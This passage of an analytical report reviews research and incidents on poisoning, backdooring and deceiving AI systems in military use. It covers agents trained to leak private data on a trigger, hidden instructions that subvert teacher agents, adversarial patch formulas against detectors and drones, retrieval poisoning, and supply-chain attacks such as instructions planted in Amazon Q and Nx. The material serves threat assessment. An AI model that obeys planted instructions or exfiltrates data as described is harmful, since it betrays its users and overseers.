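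The 92.7 per cent success rate overstates the chance on a single try, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if any of them ran the program. The poison was also 0.1 per cent of their training text, or about 500,000 documents. When they cut it to 2,500 documents, still ten times the 250 in the earlier result, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of requests in the one model they trained. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get 500,000 documents into a training set. The 250-document result therefore shouldn't be taken as the number of documents needed to produce a harmful agent.

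Experiments disagree on whether larger models resist poisoning better. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the company-name trigger worked on 13.1 per cent of requests to the smallest model, 51.9 per cent to the middle one and 92.7 per cent to the largest. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they used planted comments to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the text raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after the model was trained on clean data to act as an assistant. Smaller models kept more of the bias. Both results may be right, since a general preference for a brand differs from a fixed response to a trigger. The largest models in any of these pretraining experiments, from 2025, had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial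 models are far larger.

Experiments on later stages of training also give mixed results on whether backdoors survive further training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), corrupting 2 per cent of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. A round of clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, switched it off. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a wider range of backdoors in agents and reports that further fine-tuning can erase, weaken or reroute them, or leave them intact.

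Later training seems to remove a backdoor if it corrects the behaviour the backdoor changed, but not if it teaches something else, which would explain several of these results. Preference training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, which was what the first backdoor had undone. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but it dealt with harmful conversation rather than computer commands, and their backdoor survived. If this explanation is right, an armed force that adapts a commercial model to its own staff work can't rely on that training to remove any backdoor the model already contains.

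### Agents that learn from poisoned examples

Developers often train agents on traces, step-by-step records of another agent or a person doing a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to corrupt this process. Their agents either handled customer requests for an online shop or navigated websites, and the hidden behaviour was to send private information to an outside server.

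The simplest attack added poisoned traces to the training set, and it could fail if there were slightly too few of them. With 100 poisoned traces among about 4,000 clean ones, the shop agent leaked data in 97 per cent of tests where the trigger was present. With 80 it leaked in 1 per cent, and with 40 it never did. The attack had no effect on the web agent with fewer than 225 poisoned traces, but with 454, or 1 per cent of its training set, the agent leaked 99 per cent of the time.

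For the second attack, the researchers assumed that the developer had downloaded a model that already contained a backdoor and then trained it on clean data. They retrained the shop agent to handle airline customers, and it still leaked data in more than 90 per cent of tests after training on as many as 5,000 clean examples. The web agent leaked data in every test.

The third attack uses indirect prompt injection to poison training data. Companies now save money by letting a strong "teacher" agent explore websites and tools, then training a cheaper "student" on what it did. The experimenters hid instructions in a tool's output or in the code of a web page. When the teacher obeyed, its mistake entered the student's training set as an example to copy. Hidden instructions fooled the student in 17 per cent of shop tests and 41 per cent of web tests before this training, and in 100 and 92 per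 cent afterwards. The attacker did not need access to the training set, so a contractor could secure it perfectly and still collect poisoned data.

Training also made the poisoned agents better at their tasks, because most of the traces were good examples, so a developer who looked only at the completion rate would see an improvement. Reinforcement learning that rewarded finished tasks made the shop agent even better but did not remove the backdoor, since leaking the data did not stop the agent from finishing. The attack worked equally well on a model with 32 billion parameters, though the experimenters fine-tuned that model rather than poisoning its pretraining.

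These success rates apply only when the trigger appears and the agent can reach the outside server. A classified network that blocks such traffic would prevent this leak, but a backdoor could still make the agent delete files or change someone's permissions.

### TNO's military vehicles

The closest public test on a military detector comes from TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation. Large military image sets are rarely public, so Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from online material. They put a small coloured patch on some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck", so that the detector would report a truck whenever the patch was in view. In a war, the enemy could fix a printed copy of the patch to a tank.

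The attack worked poorly. With 20 per cent of the training images poisoned, which the team tried only on the newer of two detectors, it never succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time. With 30 per cent poisoned, its best success rate was 39.4 per cent. Its highest rate overall, 52.2 per cent, was against the older detector with 40 per cent poisoned. At that level, the detector's F1 score on ordinary images, which reflects both missed vehicles and wrong labels, fell from 94.2 to 71.5 out of 100, so even a routine test would have exposed the problem. The attack had done better in its inventors' tests on everyday photographs, with success rates of 48.5 and 75.7 per cent on two standard collections with 30 per cent poisoned.

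The figures for military vehicles, though modest, probably exaggerate the patch's effect. Liezenga and colleagues poisoned images by falsely labelling the vehicles in them as trucks, and at the highest rate they did this to two in every five training images. A detector trained on so many false labels will start to report tanks as trucks with or without the patch. When they tested their detectors on clean images, the share wrongly reported as trucks was often as high as on patched images, and sometimes higher.

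In an invented example, a detector mistakes 45 per cent of patched tanks for trucks, but also 40 per cent of unpatched tanks. The attack success rate is 45 per cent, yet the patch accounts for only 5 percentage points. The team added the 20 per cent rate to separate the patch's effect from errors that occur without it, and most of the attack's success disappeared when there were fewer wrong labels.

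The test has other limits, which could mean that it overstates or understates the threat. The patches were digital, so nobody knows how the detector would respond to a printed one in rain or at an angle. Most of the pictures were taken from ground level, while many military detectors look down from the air. Larger patches didn't reliably work better than smaller ones, so an attacker would have needed a lot of trial and error. But other researchers have poisoned image classifiers without changing any labels. Classifiers only have to name what is in a picture, but Liezenga and colleagues warn that a version of those methods for detectors would be much more dangerous than the method they tried.

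### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

The experiments with poisoning rates of 0.00016 per cent and 40 per cent used similar numbers of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 documents. A fifth of TNO's 1,456 images is 291, but the team poisoned fewer than that because it set some images aside for testing. The percentages differ so much almost entirely because of the amount of clean data around the poison.

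The two teams also tested different things. Souly and colleagues held the amount of poison constant, added clean data and found that the attack didn't weaken. Liezenga and colleagues held the dataset constant and increased the poisoned share. Their result suggests that a few hundred poisoned images were too few to make this attack work on this detector, which is compatible with 250 poisoned documents being enough to make a language model produce gibberish.

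The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies greatly with the behaviour they want to implant. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested a backdoor that biased a model's answers to one type of task. With ten poisoned examples in the fine-tuning set, the average success rate across 12 models was 38.8 per cent. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on an agent with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000 examples.

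| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, image model | Wrong label for one chosen picture | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | Gibberish | 250 | 0.00016% | Worked (scored by perplexity) |
| Hu and colleagues, company-name trigger | Running the attacker's program | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% within 32 tries |
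| Hu and colleagues, rare-character trigger | Running the attacker's program | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% within 32 tries |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop agent | Leaking private data | 100 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Liezenga and colleagues, newer detector | Reporting a truck | Under 300 | 20% | 10% at most |
| Liezenga and colleagues, older detector | Reporting a truck | Under 600 | 40% | 52.2% at most |

TNO's result offers less reassurance to an armed force with a large collection of images. In a small dataset, enough poison to implant a backdoor also ruins ordinary accuracy, which reveals the attack. If detectors behave like language models, the same few hundred poisoned images in a much larger dataset would implant the backdoor without reducing ordinary accuracy. *SilentCall* similarly reports that clean examples kept backdoors in agents hidden until the trigger appeared. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026)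 reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect, though it found this in small models and mostly for harmless traits such as a preference for owls.

To test how the amount of clean data changes the effect of poisoning, researchers could add the same 500 poisoned images to sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 clean ones, train a detector on each set, and compare its errors on patched and unpatched vehicles. None of these teams has done this, partly because large military image sets are hard to obtain.

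### Finding the poison in a large dataset

TNO's team also built a tool, AutoDetect, to find patched images before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder was trained on everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but strange patches badly. AutoDetect measures the error in each small area of an image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high. It doesn't need access to the detector, and it needs only a small set of clean military images, 99 in the team's case, to learn what a normal error looks like.

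On the military vehicles, AutoDetect scored 0.941 for area under the curve. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The best rival the team ran on the same images scored 0.902. AutoDetect was much weaker on small patches. On a collection of everyday photographs, its standard version scored 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide, no better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can do much harm, but in their attack on the newer detector, a 10-pixel patch worked best at the 30 per cent rate.

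The test set was half poisoned, because every image appeared in it twice, once with a patch and once without. The area-under-the-curve score doesn't depend on that proportion, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If *p* is the poisoning rate, *t* the share of poisoned images that a tool catches and *f* the share of clean images that it wrongly flags, then the share of its alarms that are real is

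*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In a training set of one million images, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are poisoned, a tool that catches 95 per cent of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones would find 950 of the poisoned images. It would also flag 49,950 of the 999,000 clean images, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. If half the set were poisoned, 95 per cent of the same tool's alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real at the lower poisoning rate, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

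The tool would still save a great deal of work. At ten seconds an image, one analyst could check all 50,900 flagged images in about 140 hours, compared with nearly 2,800 hours for the full million. But an analyst who has seen 50 harmless images in a row may click past the next one even if it is poisoned.

False alarms have been a worse problem for tools that check agents. Boisvert and colleagues tested one that looks for backdoors in the trained model rather than in the data. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97 per cent of the harmless airline tasks and all the harmless web tasks, which made it unusable in practice. The examples of normal activity used to train it were too different from the real work.

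A developer with plenty of data could skip the inspection and throw away everything the tool flags. In the example, this would lose 5 per cent of the clean images. A company training on web pictures could easily spare them, but the loss might seriously hurt an armed force, because the flagged images are likely to include unusual vehicles and camouflage, which are the hardest to replace. Fifty poisoned images would also stay in the set, and the defender doesn't know whether that is enough for the attack to work. In the web agent experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, the best filter caught 69 per cent of the 1,242 poisoned traces without flagging any clean ones. It missed about 370, well above the 225 at which the backdoor had begun to work.

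## Experiments on deceiving AI systems in use

An enemy can also fool a model trained on clean data by putting a pattern on a vehicle, adding static to a radio call or inserting a paragraph into a document. Attacks on images work very well when the attacker can edit the image file. Researchers disagree about how well they work outdoors, where the attacker can't edit the file or control the camera.

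### The mathematics of evasion

An image classifier takes in a picture *x*, which is a long list of pixel values, and gives each possible label a score. Training adjusts the model's parameters, *θ*, to lower a quantity called the loss, *L*, which is large when the correct label *y* gets a low score. An evasion attack runs the same machinery the other way. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a change to the picture, *δ*, that makes the loss as large as possible:

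maximise *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) over *δ*, subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*.

The limit *ε* is the most the attacker may change any one value. If values run from 0 to 255 and *ε* is 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change a person would hardly notice.

Nobody could try every combination of changes, so attackers follow the gradient, ∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*, which shows whether raising a pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The quickest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full *ε* in the harmful direction:

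*δᵢ* = *ε* × sign(∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*).

Each change has almost no effect on its own, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Suppose changing each value shifts the model's scores by 0.0001 in the attacker's favour. The total shift is then about 15. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the scores by only about 0.04, because most of its effects cancel out. This is why a model can classify a grainy photograph correctly but mistake an altered picture of a castle for a triceratops.

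A printed patch can change its own area as much as the attacker likes, so the limit is on its size rather than on *ε*. It also has to work from many viewpoints. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, designed patches to hide cars from above by choosing the pattern *P* that minimises the average, over many training pictures, of

*S*(*P*) + *a* × *N*(*P*) + *b* × *V*(*P*).

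Here *S* is the detector's highest objectness score, its confidence that the picture contains any object. *N* is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, *V* is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and *a* and *b* set how much the penalties count. Before scoring each picture, the program pastes in the patch at a slightly different size, brightness and contrast, and rotates it by up to 20 degrees, so that the final pattern doesn't depend on one exact view.

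Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that strips laid around a car cut its objectness score by 33 per cent without the smoothness penalty and by 81 per cent with a moderate one. A very heavy penalty smoothed the pattern into almost a single colour, and the reduction fell to 47 per cent.

### Height, angle, light and weather

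A patch can only work if the camera resolves its pattern. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express this as

*ρ* = *R* × *g* / *s*,

where *R* is the number of coloured cells along one side of the patch, *s* is the length of that side in metres, *g* is the width of ground that one image pixel covers, and *ρ* is the number of cells that the camera blends into each pixel. Their patch had 256 cells along a two-metre side. At a height where a pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, *ρ* is about 7, and the whole design reaches the model as a blurred square roughly 36 pixels wide. With the same lens, flying twice as high would halve that width.

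Shrestha and colleagues used a flight simulator to measure how height, angle and light affected the attack. They tested it on a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle, and they had full knowledge of how the model worked. From almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres and 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Angle mattered nearly as much. Across all heights, success fell from 29 per cent within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light made less difference, with success rates of 17 per cent in the morning and 11 per cent in the evening.

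The attacker also has to choose one pattern in advance. Shrestha and colleagues tailored a separate printable decal to each of 24 pictures, and every decal succeeded. A single decal designed for all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded on 42 per cent of the same pictures. Many striking examples of these attacks use patterns fitted to one picture, and such patterns don't work against a moving camera.

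The evidence on weather comes almost entirely from simulation. In the tests by Du and colleagues, artificial rain, snow and fog reduced a roof patch's effect on the objectness score from 71 to 62 per cent. Including such weather in the design process didn't help. But weather also harms the detector, so an enemy who can wait for fog may not need a patch. Woo and Lee measured this harm with mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses vehicles or reports false ones. With no patch, simulated weather lowered the score from 56 to 34.

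### RAND's case for scepticism

The most thorough argument that armed forces can worry less about evasion comes from RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined an American force using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio calls to find one valuable enemy vehicle. They studied only how the enemy might hide the vehicle and left decoys for later work.

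They began with what an attacker has to know. They trained a classifier that labelled 73 per cent of small everyday pictures correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
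| Neither | 18% |

An attacker without the parameters has to train a substitute model and design the attack on that. In this test, such attacks usually carried over to the real classifier. Even when the team blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent. These results fit badly with the study's main finding that high knowledge requirements make attacks hard. Secrecy forces the enemy to collect and label data, which takes time and money, but it gave this classifier little protection. However, the test also favoured the attacker by allowing changes to every pixel.

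Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence against theft, in which the defender divides the training data among several models and keeps some of them in reserve. This lowered accuracy under attack. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, were only 10 to 12 per cent accurate, compared with 18 per cent for the full model under the same attack.

The outdoor trial better supports the sceptics. The team drove a Jeep around a remote site with thick foliage and open desert while a professional drone pilot filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They put printed patches on the vehicle and along its route, and gave the attacker full knowledge of all three detectors. When they pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches could still confuse the detectors at about 100 feet (30 metres), but above that height the camera could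 no longer resolve the pattern. Military surveillance aircraft may fly at 25,000 feet and watch from many kilometres away. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at that distance.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated that if a patch fooled the detector in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to plot its course. That calculation treats the frames as independent. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer at a stretch.

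Paint makes little difference to imaging radar, which builds a picture from reflected radio pulses. The team therefore simulated corner reflectors, cheap pieces of metal that bounce the pulses straight back and show up as bright spots. A foot-wide reflector on each vehicle lowered a radar detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56. In practice, a bright spot might also prompt the searchers to send a camera for a closer look.

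Simple changes to voice recordings reduced a speaker-identification program's accuracy more than a mathematically calculated attack did. The program identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time, but only 70 per cent when the team added calculated static that people can't hear. Ordinary white noise reduced its accuracy to 56 per cent, and lowering the sampling rate, which records the sound in less detail, reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team had designed the calculated static to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification. They also noted a newer method that fooled speaker identification over the air in 70 to 100 per cent of tests, though mostly with a loudspeaker beside a microphone in a quiet room.

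They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, partly because cheaper methods often work better. Only the voice test compares the two approaches directly. The Jeep trial compared patches with no patches, so it can't show whether a camouflage net would have done better, although a net also hides the vehicle from people.

### Printed patterns against cars and drones

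Du and colleagues fixed printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres to the roofs of three real cars and filmed them from a building 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres, twice the height at which RAND's patches failed. Depending on the car and the light, the patches cut the average objectness score to between 20 and 75 per cent of normal. With a detector that reports anything above 0.5, a car that usually scores 0.9 would be missed if its score fell to 0.18 but still detected if it fell only to 0.68.

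Strips laid on the ground around the car worked better than roof patches in computer tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee repeat these outdoor figures and credit them to the earlier trial, so their 2026 publication isn't a second confirmation. Their own tests were digital and included a random roof pattern as a control. The random pattern lowered the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 20 and an optimised one lowered it to 6, so most of the drop came from covering the roof with something colourful.

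Shrestha and colleagues found the same problem with four detectors. A decal of the same size without the optimised pattern accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success. They then printed their best decal, stuck it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances equivalent to about 21 to 49 metres. None of the 21 attempts at those distances worked, and the session's one success came at closer range. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of 21 failures in a row. The trial therefore makes a high success rate unlikely but can't rule out the 12.1 per cent that the simulation predicted.

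Model cars are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale models for what it calls real-world tests. Some military-minded work does not go even that far. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents clothing patterns as a digital tool for testing detectors and explicitly does not claim that they provide physical stealth.

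At very short range, attackers have fooled real products without ever seeing their software. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, opened umbrellas printed with patterns in front of drones that automatically follow a person. Such a drone's tracking model draws a box around the person, and the drone keeps its distance by keeping that box the same size. The pattern makes the model draw the box around a small part of the umbrella instead. The drone's software takes the smaller box to mean that the person is moving away, so the drone flies closer. If the box shrinks to half its width, the drone has to halve its distance to restore it.

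The team flew each of three consumer drones ten times. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres in six flights, close enough to catch with a net gun, and within 6 metres in three. The two lighter drones, which normally follow at about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight of their flights. The team also tested a drone of its own, whose tracking model it knew. The best umbrellas closed the distance to half a metre every time, but an experimenter carried this drone by hand for safety.

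Only one of the printed patterns worked on the consumer drones, and it looked like a standing person. In digital tests, that type of pattern did slightly worse on average than an ordinary photograph of the person the drone was following (34 against 36 per cent). The flights with consumer drones didn't include an umbrella with such a photograph, so the pattern may have worked partly because it looked like a person. A soldier could use the technique to bring down a small scout drone, but it would be a poor defence against an attack drone, which is already trying to get as close as possible.

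### Attacks on combined sensors

RAND's advice to combine sensors relied on attacks being able to fool only one kind at a time. Within a year, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) described a patch that fooled ordinary and infrared cameras at once when used on real objects. Later designs aim to do this in changing temperatures, which have been a problem for patches that rely on being hot or cold.

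Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, build their pattern from different materials. The heat that a surface radiates is

*j* = *e* × *σ* × *T*⁴,

where *T* is its absolute temperature, *σ* is a physical constant and *e* is its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Polished aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and industrial ceramic about 0.90. At the same temperature, ceramic radiates six times as much heat as aluminium, whether the day is hot or cold, so an infrared camera should always see the pattern. A coating gives each piece whatever visible colour the attacker needs.

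On drone images, the patch succeeded against five detectors 64 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 11 per cent for a random patch. In simulated snow, desert and city streets at night, it succeeded 54 to 59 per cent of the time. All of these tests took place on a computer. The formula also leaves out the heat that a shiny surface reflects from its surroundings. Huang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings, but a truck that has stood cold overnight might show the pattern much less clearly.

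These designs weaken RAND's advice for drones that carry a normal and an infrared camera. They do much less to the combination RAND studied, since a patch has little effect on radar and none on intercepted radio calls. That combination has its own weakness, which Zhang and colleagues illustrated with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The software also threw away its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, which happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. RAND's team recommended keeping one continuous track of each object and adding every sensor's reports to it.

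### Planted documents and hidden instructions

An AI staff assistant often answers from a collection of documents, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that roughly represents its subject. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the language model's input. If an intelligence analyst asks about traffic over a bridge, the model writes its answer from whatever the collection holds about that bridge.

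An attacker has to plant a passage that the software will retrieve and that the model will then treat as true or follow as an instruction. If the software retrieves the passage for a share *r* of the relevant questions, and the model accepts or follows it in a share *o* of those cases, the attack succeeds at a rate of *r* × *o*. For example, if *r* is 50 per cent and *o* is 40 per cent, the attack would corrupt 20 per cent of the answers to those questions. An experiment that gives the passage directly to the model measures only *o*, so it overstates how often the attack would succeed.

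The passage may simply contain false information. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes an attack that uses camouflaged documents. As part of the preparation, a language model writes five harmless drafts for each question, each about 100 words long. They read like ordinary search results and don't state the answer outright. A filter that looks for strange wording or blunt claims would probably flag little of this text.

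Indirect prompt injection plants instructions in documents that an AI system retrieves. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives three reasons why it is a serious threat to document collections. Checks on the user's question miss the attack because the question itself is harmless. Models tend to treat retrieved text as trustworthy because it arrives through the system's own channel. A single document can also affect every user whose question retrieves it. The attacker can publish the document on a web page that the system indexes, or submit it through a normal route such as a support ticket, with the instructions hidden from human reviewers.

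Boisvert and colleagues tested a shop agent before training it on any poisoned data, and it obeyed hidden instructions in 17 per cent of tests. Military assistants may do better or worse, but at that rate a planted report that came up in 200 staff questions a day would succeed about 34 times, and one success is enough for a spy who wants a single secret file.

Defenders can screen documents as they enter the collection and remove text that people can't see. This should catch some hidden instructions but not a plausible false report about a bridge. If the screening is strict, most of its alarms would be false, as AutoDetect's are when poison is rare. Preventing the assistant from sending messages or opening other files would stop a leak, but the analyst could still get a wrong answer. Many people use an assistant to avoid reading the original documents, so links to those documents help only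 the analysts who still read them.

### Which results carry over to the field

The physical trials differ so much in set-up that their success rates aren't directly comparable.

| Trial | Target | Distance | Attacker's knowledge of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Jeep | Up to about 120 m | Full | Patches failed above about 30 m |
| Du and colleagues | Three cars | 40 and 60 m | Full | Roof patches cut the score to 20–75% of normal |
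| Shrestha and colleagues | Two model cars | Equivalent of 21–49 m | Full | No success in 21 attempts |
| Xie and colleagues | Three consumer drones | 2–12 m | None | Six of ten flights pulled within 9 m; six and eight of ten crashed |

Close-range attacks on small, cheap drones are the most likely to work in a war, because Xie and colleagues beat finished products in flight without seeing their software. A patch on a vehicle's roof could plausibly fool a low-flying drone if the enemy has stolen the detector or built a good imitation, but it is much less likely to fool a distant aircraft. The limit depends on how many pixels the patch fills rather than on a fixed height, so a camera with a longer lens gives the detector a better view of both the vehicle and the patch. RAND's team suggested running several models on the same image at different scales, since a pattern is unlikely to fool all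 of them.

The very high success rates come mostly from tests in which the pattern was pasted into the image digitally, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, or the pattern was fitted to a single picture. None of the trials used a fielded military system, though SABER, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is meant to test battlefield AI under more realistic conditions. For now, an army has little reason to choose an optimised patch over the decoys and jamming that soldiers already use, unless it can show that the patch works better than a plain object of the same size.

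Text attacks lose much less of their effect outside the laboratory than printed patterns do. Distance, glare and a bad angle weaken a pattern, but a planted sentence usually reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it. The attacker still has to get the document into the collection the model searches and make it rank highly for the right question. If an assistant reads the open web, publishing a page may be enough to get the document in.

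## Recorded attacks on AI suppliers, models and public data

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian-linked websites, is the largest known attempt to plant text where AI systems will read it. The sites republish items from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and produce no original material. About 40 of them are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

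Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name "Portal Kombat", according to EUvsDisinfo. Viginum traced it to a web developer in Russian-occupied Crimea. An AFP report carried by Nukta puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group cited by Pulse-Z, counted about 6,000 a day that year and as many as 23,000 a day since.

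The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the network was meant to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The network could influence a chatbot through its training data or through the web pages it looks up while answering. An armed force can block those web pages, but it can't easily remove what a model learned in training.

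### How often chatbots repeat the network's claims

Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* describes a test of ten leading chatbots that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published in March 2025. The test used 15 false stories from the pro-Russian Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated them about 33 per cent of the time.

A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reports a much lower figure. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

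The team offers several reasons for the gap. NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and it counted some answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. It also didn't publish all its questions or its scoring rules, so nobody can fully check the 33 per cent figure. In a test that UTS (2025) presents as anecdotal, a writer at the University of Technology Sydney later tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called the claims false.

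The lower figure comes from only 13 prompts, repeated many times, and it averages over large differences between products. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so close to a third of its 104 answers cited the network. Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, but these results apply to the version the public used in spring 2025.

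How often the answers cited Pravda also depended on the prompt. Three prompts were about well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. Five prompts came from NewsGuard and produced 14 citations in 160 answers. The other five closely followed very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 citations in 160 answers.

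The team concluded that the cause was "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, rather than successful grooming. But the two explanations are compatible, because flooding the web with poor articles should work best on topics nobody else has written about, and the team accepts that people can create data voids deliberately. The test also provides little evidence about whether the chatbots learned false claims in training. A link shows that the chatbot found the page through a web search, whereas a claim learned in training could appear without one. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 did not rely on a Pravda link, and those falsehoods could have come from training data, another website or a hallucination.

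Data voids are probably a bigger problem for intelligence analysts than for the general public, because analysts ask about particular villages, units and laboratories, often before any reliable journalist has been there. An armed force could block 150 domains in an afternoon, but the same claims would still be available from the outlets the network copies. Hershkovitz adds that the network's material has reached several language editions of Wikipedia, which few developers would want to block. Nobody has publicly linked the network to a military decision.

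### Malicious models and packages

Criminals and unidentified hackers have used public repositories mainly to break into developers' computers. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. One model gave a computer on a South Korean research network control of any machine that loaded it. JFrog thought the uploader might have been a researcher who had gone too far.

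A year later another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models in deliberately damaged files. The hidden code was near the beginning of each file, so it ran before the loading program reached the damage and stopped. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file.

The attackers used these files to deliver ordinary malware and did not need to change what the models had learned. Such files are easier to stop than a backdoor in a model's parameters, because developers can use a file format that stores only numbers and can't run code. That format would not protect them from a poisoned model.

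Attackers have also compromised the software packages that developers use to build AI systems:

| Date | Software | Way in | What the malicious version did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ultralytics, a popular object-detection library | A flaw in the automated process that builds each release | Mined cryptocurrency on users' computers |
| July 2025 | Amazon Q, a coding assistant | A change slipped into its public code | Told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped it |
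| August 2025 | Nx, a tool for building software | A stolen publishing password | Stole passwords and keys, and told AI assistants on the same computer to look for more |
| March 2026 | LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models | Passwords stolen through a compromised security scanner | Stole passwords and keys |

A criminal group called TeamPCP carried out the LiteLLM attack. An anonymous hacker claimed responsibility for the Amazon Q attack and said the aim was to expose the company's poor security. None of the four attacks targeted a military system, and money seems to have been the usual motive. The Ultralytics attackers, for example, used their access to mine cryptocurrency, although they could have altered how a great many developers train object detectors.

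The LiteLLM attack also reached Mercor, a training data supplier that hires specialists to write and grade examples for leading AI companies. Mercor said it was one of thousands of firms affected. It disclosed a data theft, but there is no public sign that anyone altered the examples. An intruder who can steal a supplier's training data may also be able to change it, and customers would then receive corrupted data from a company they trust.

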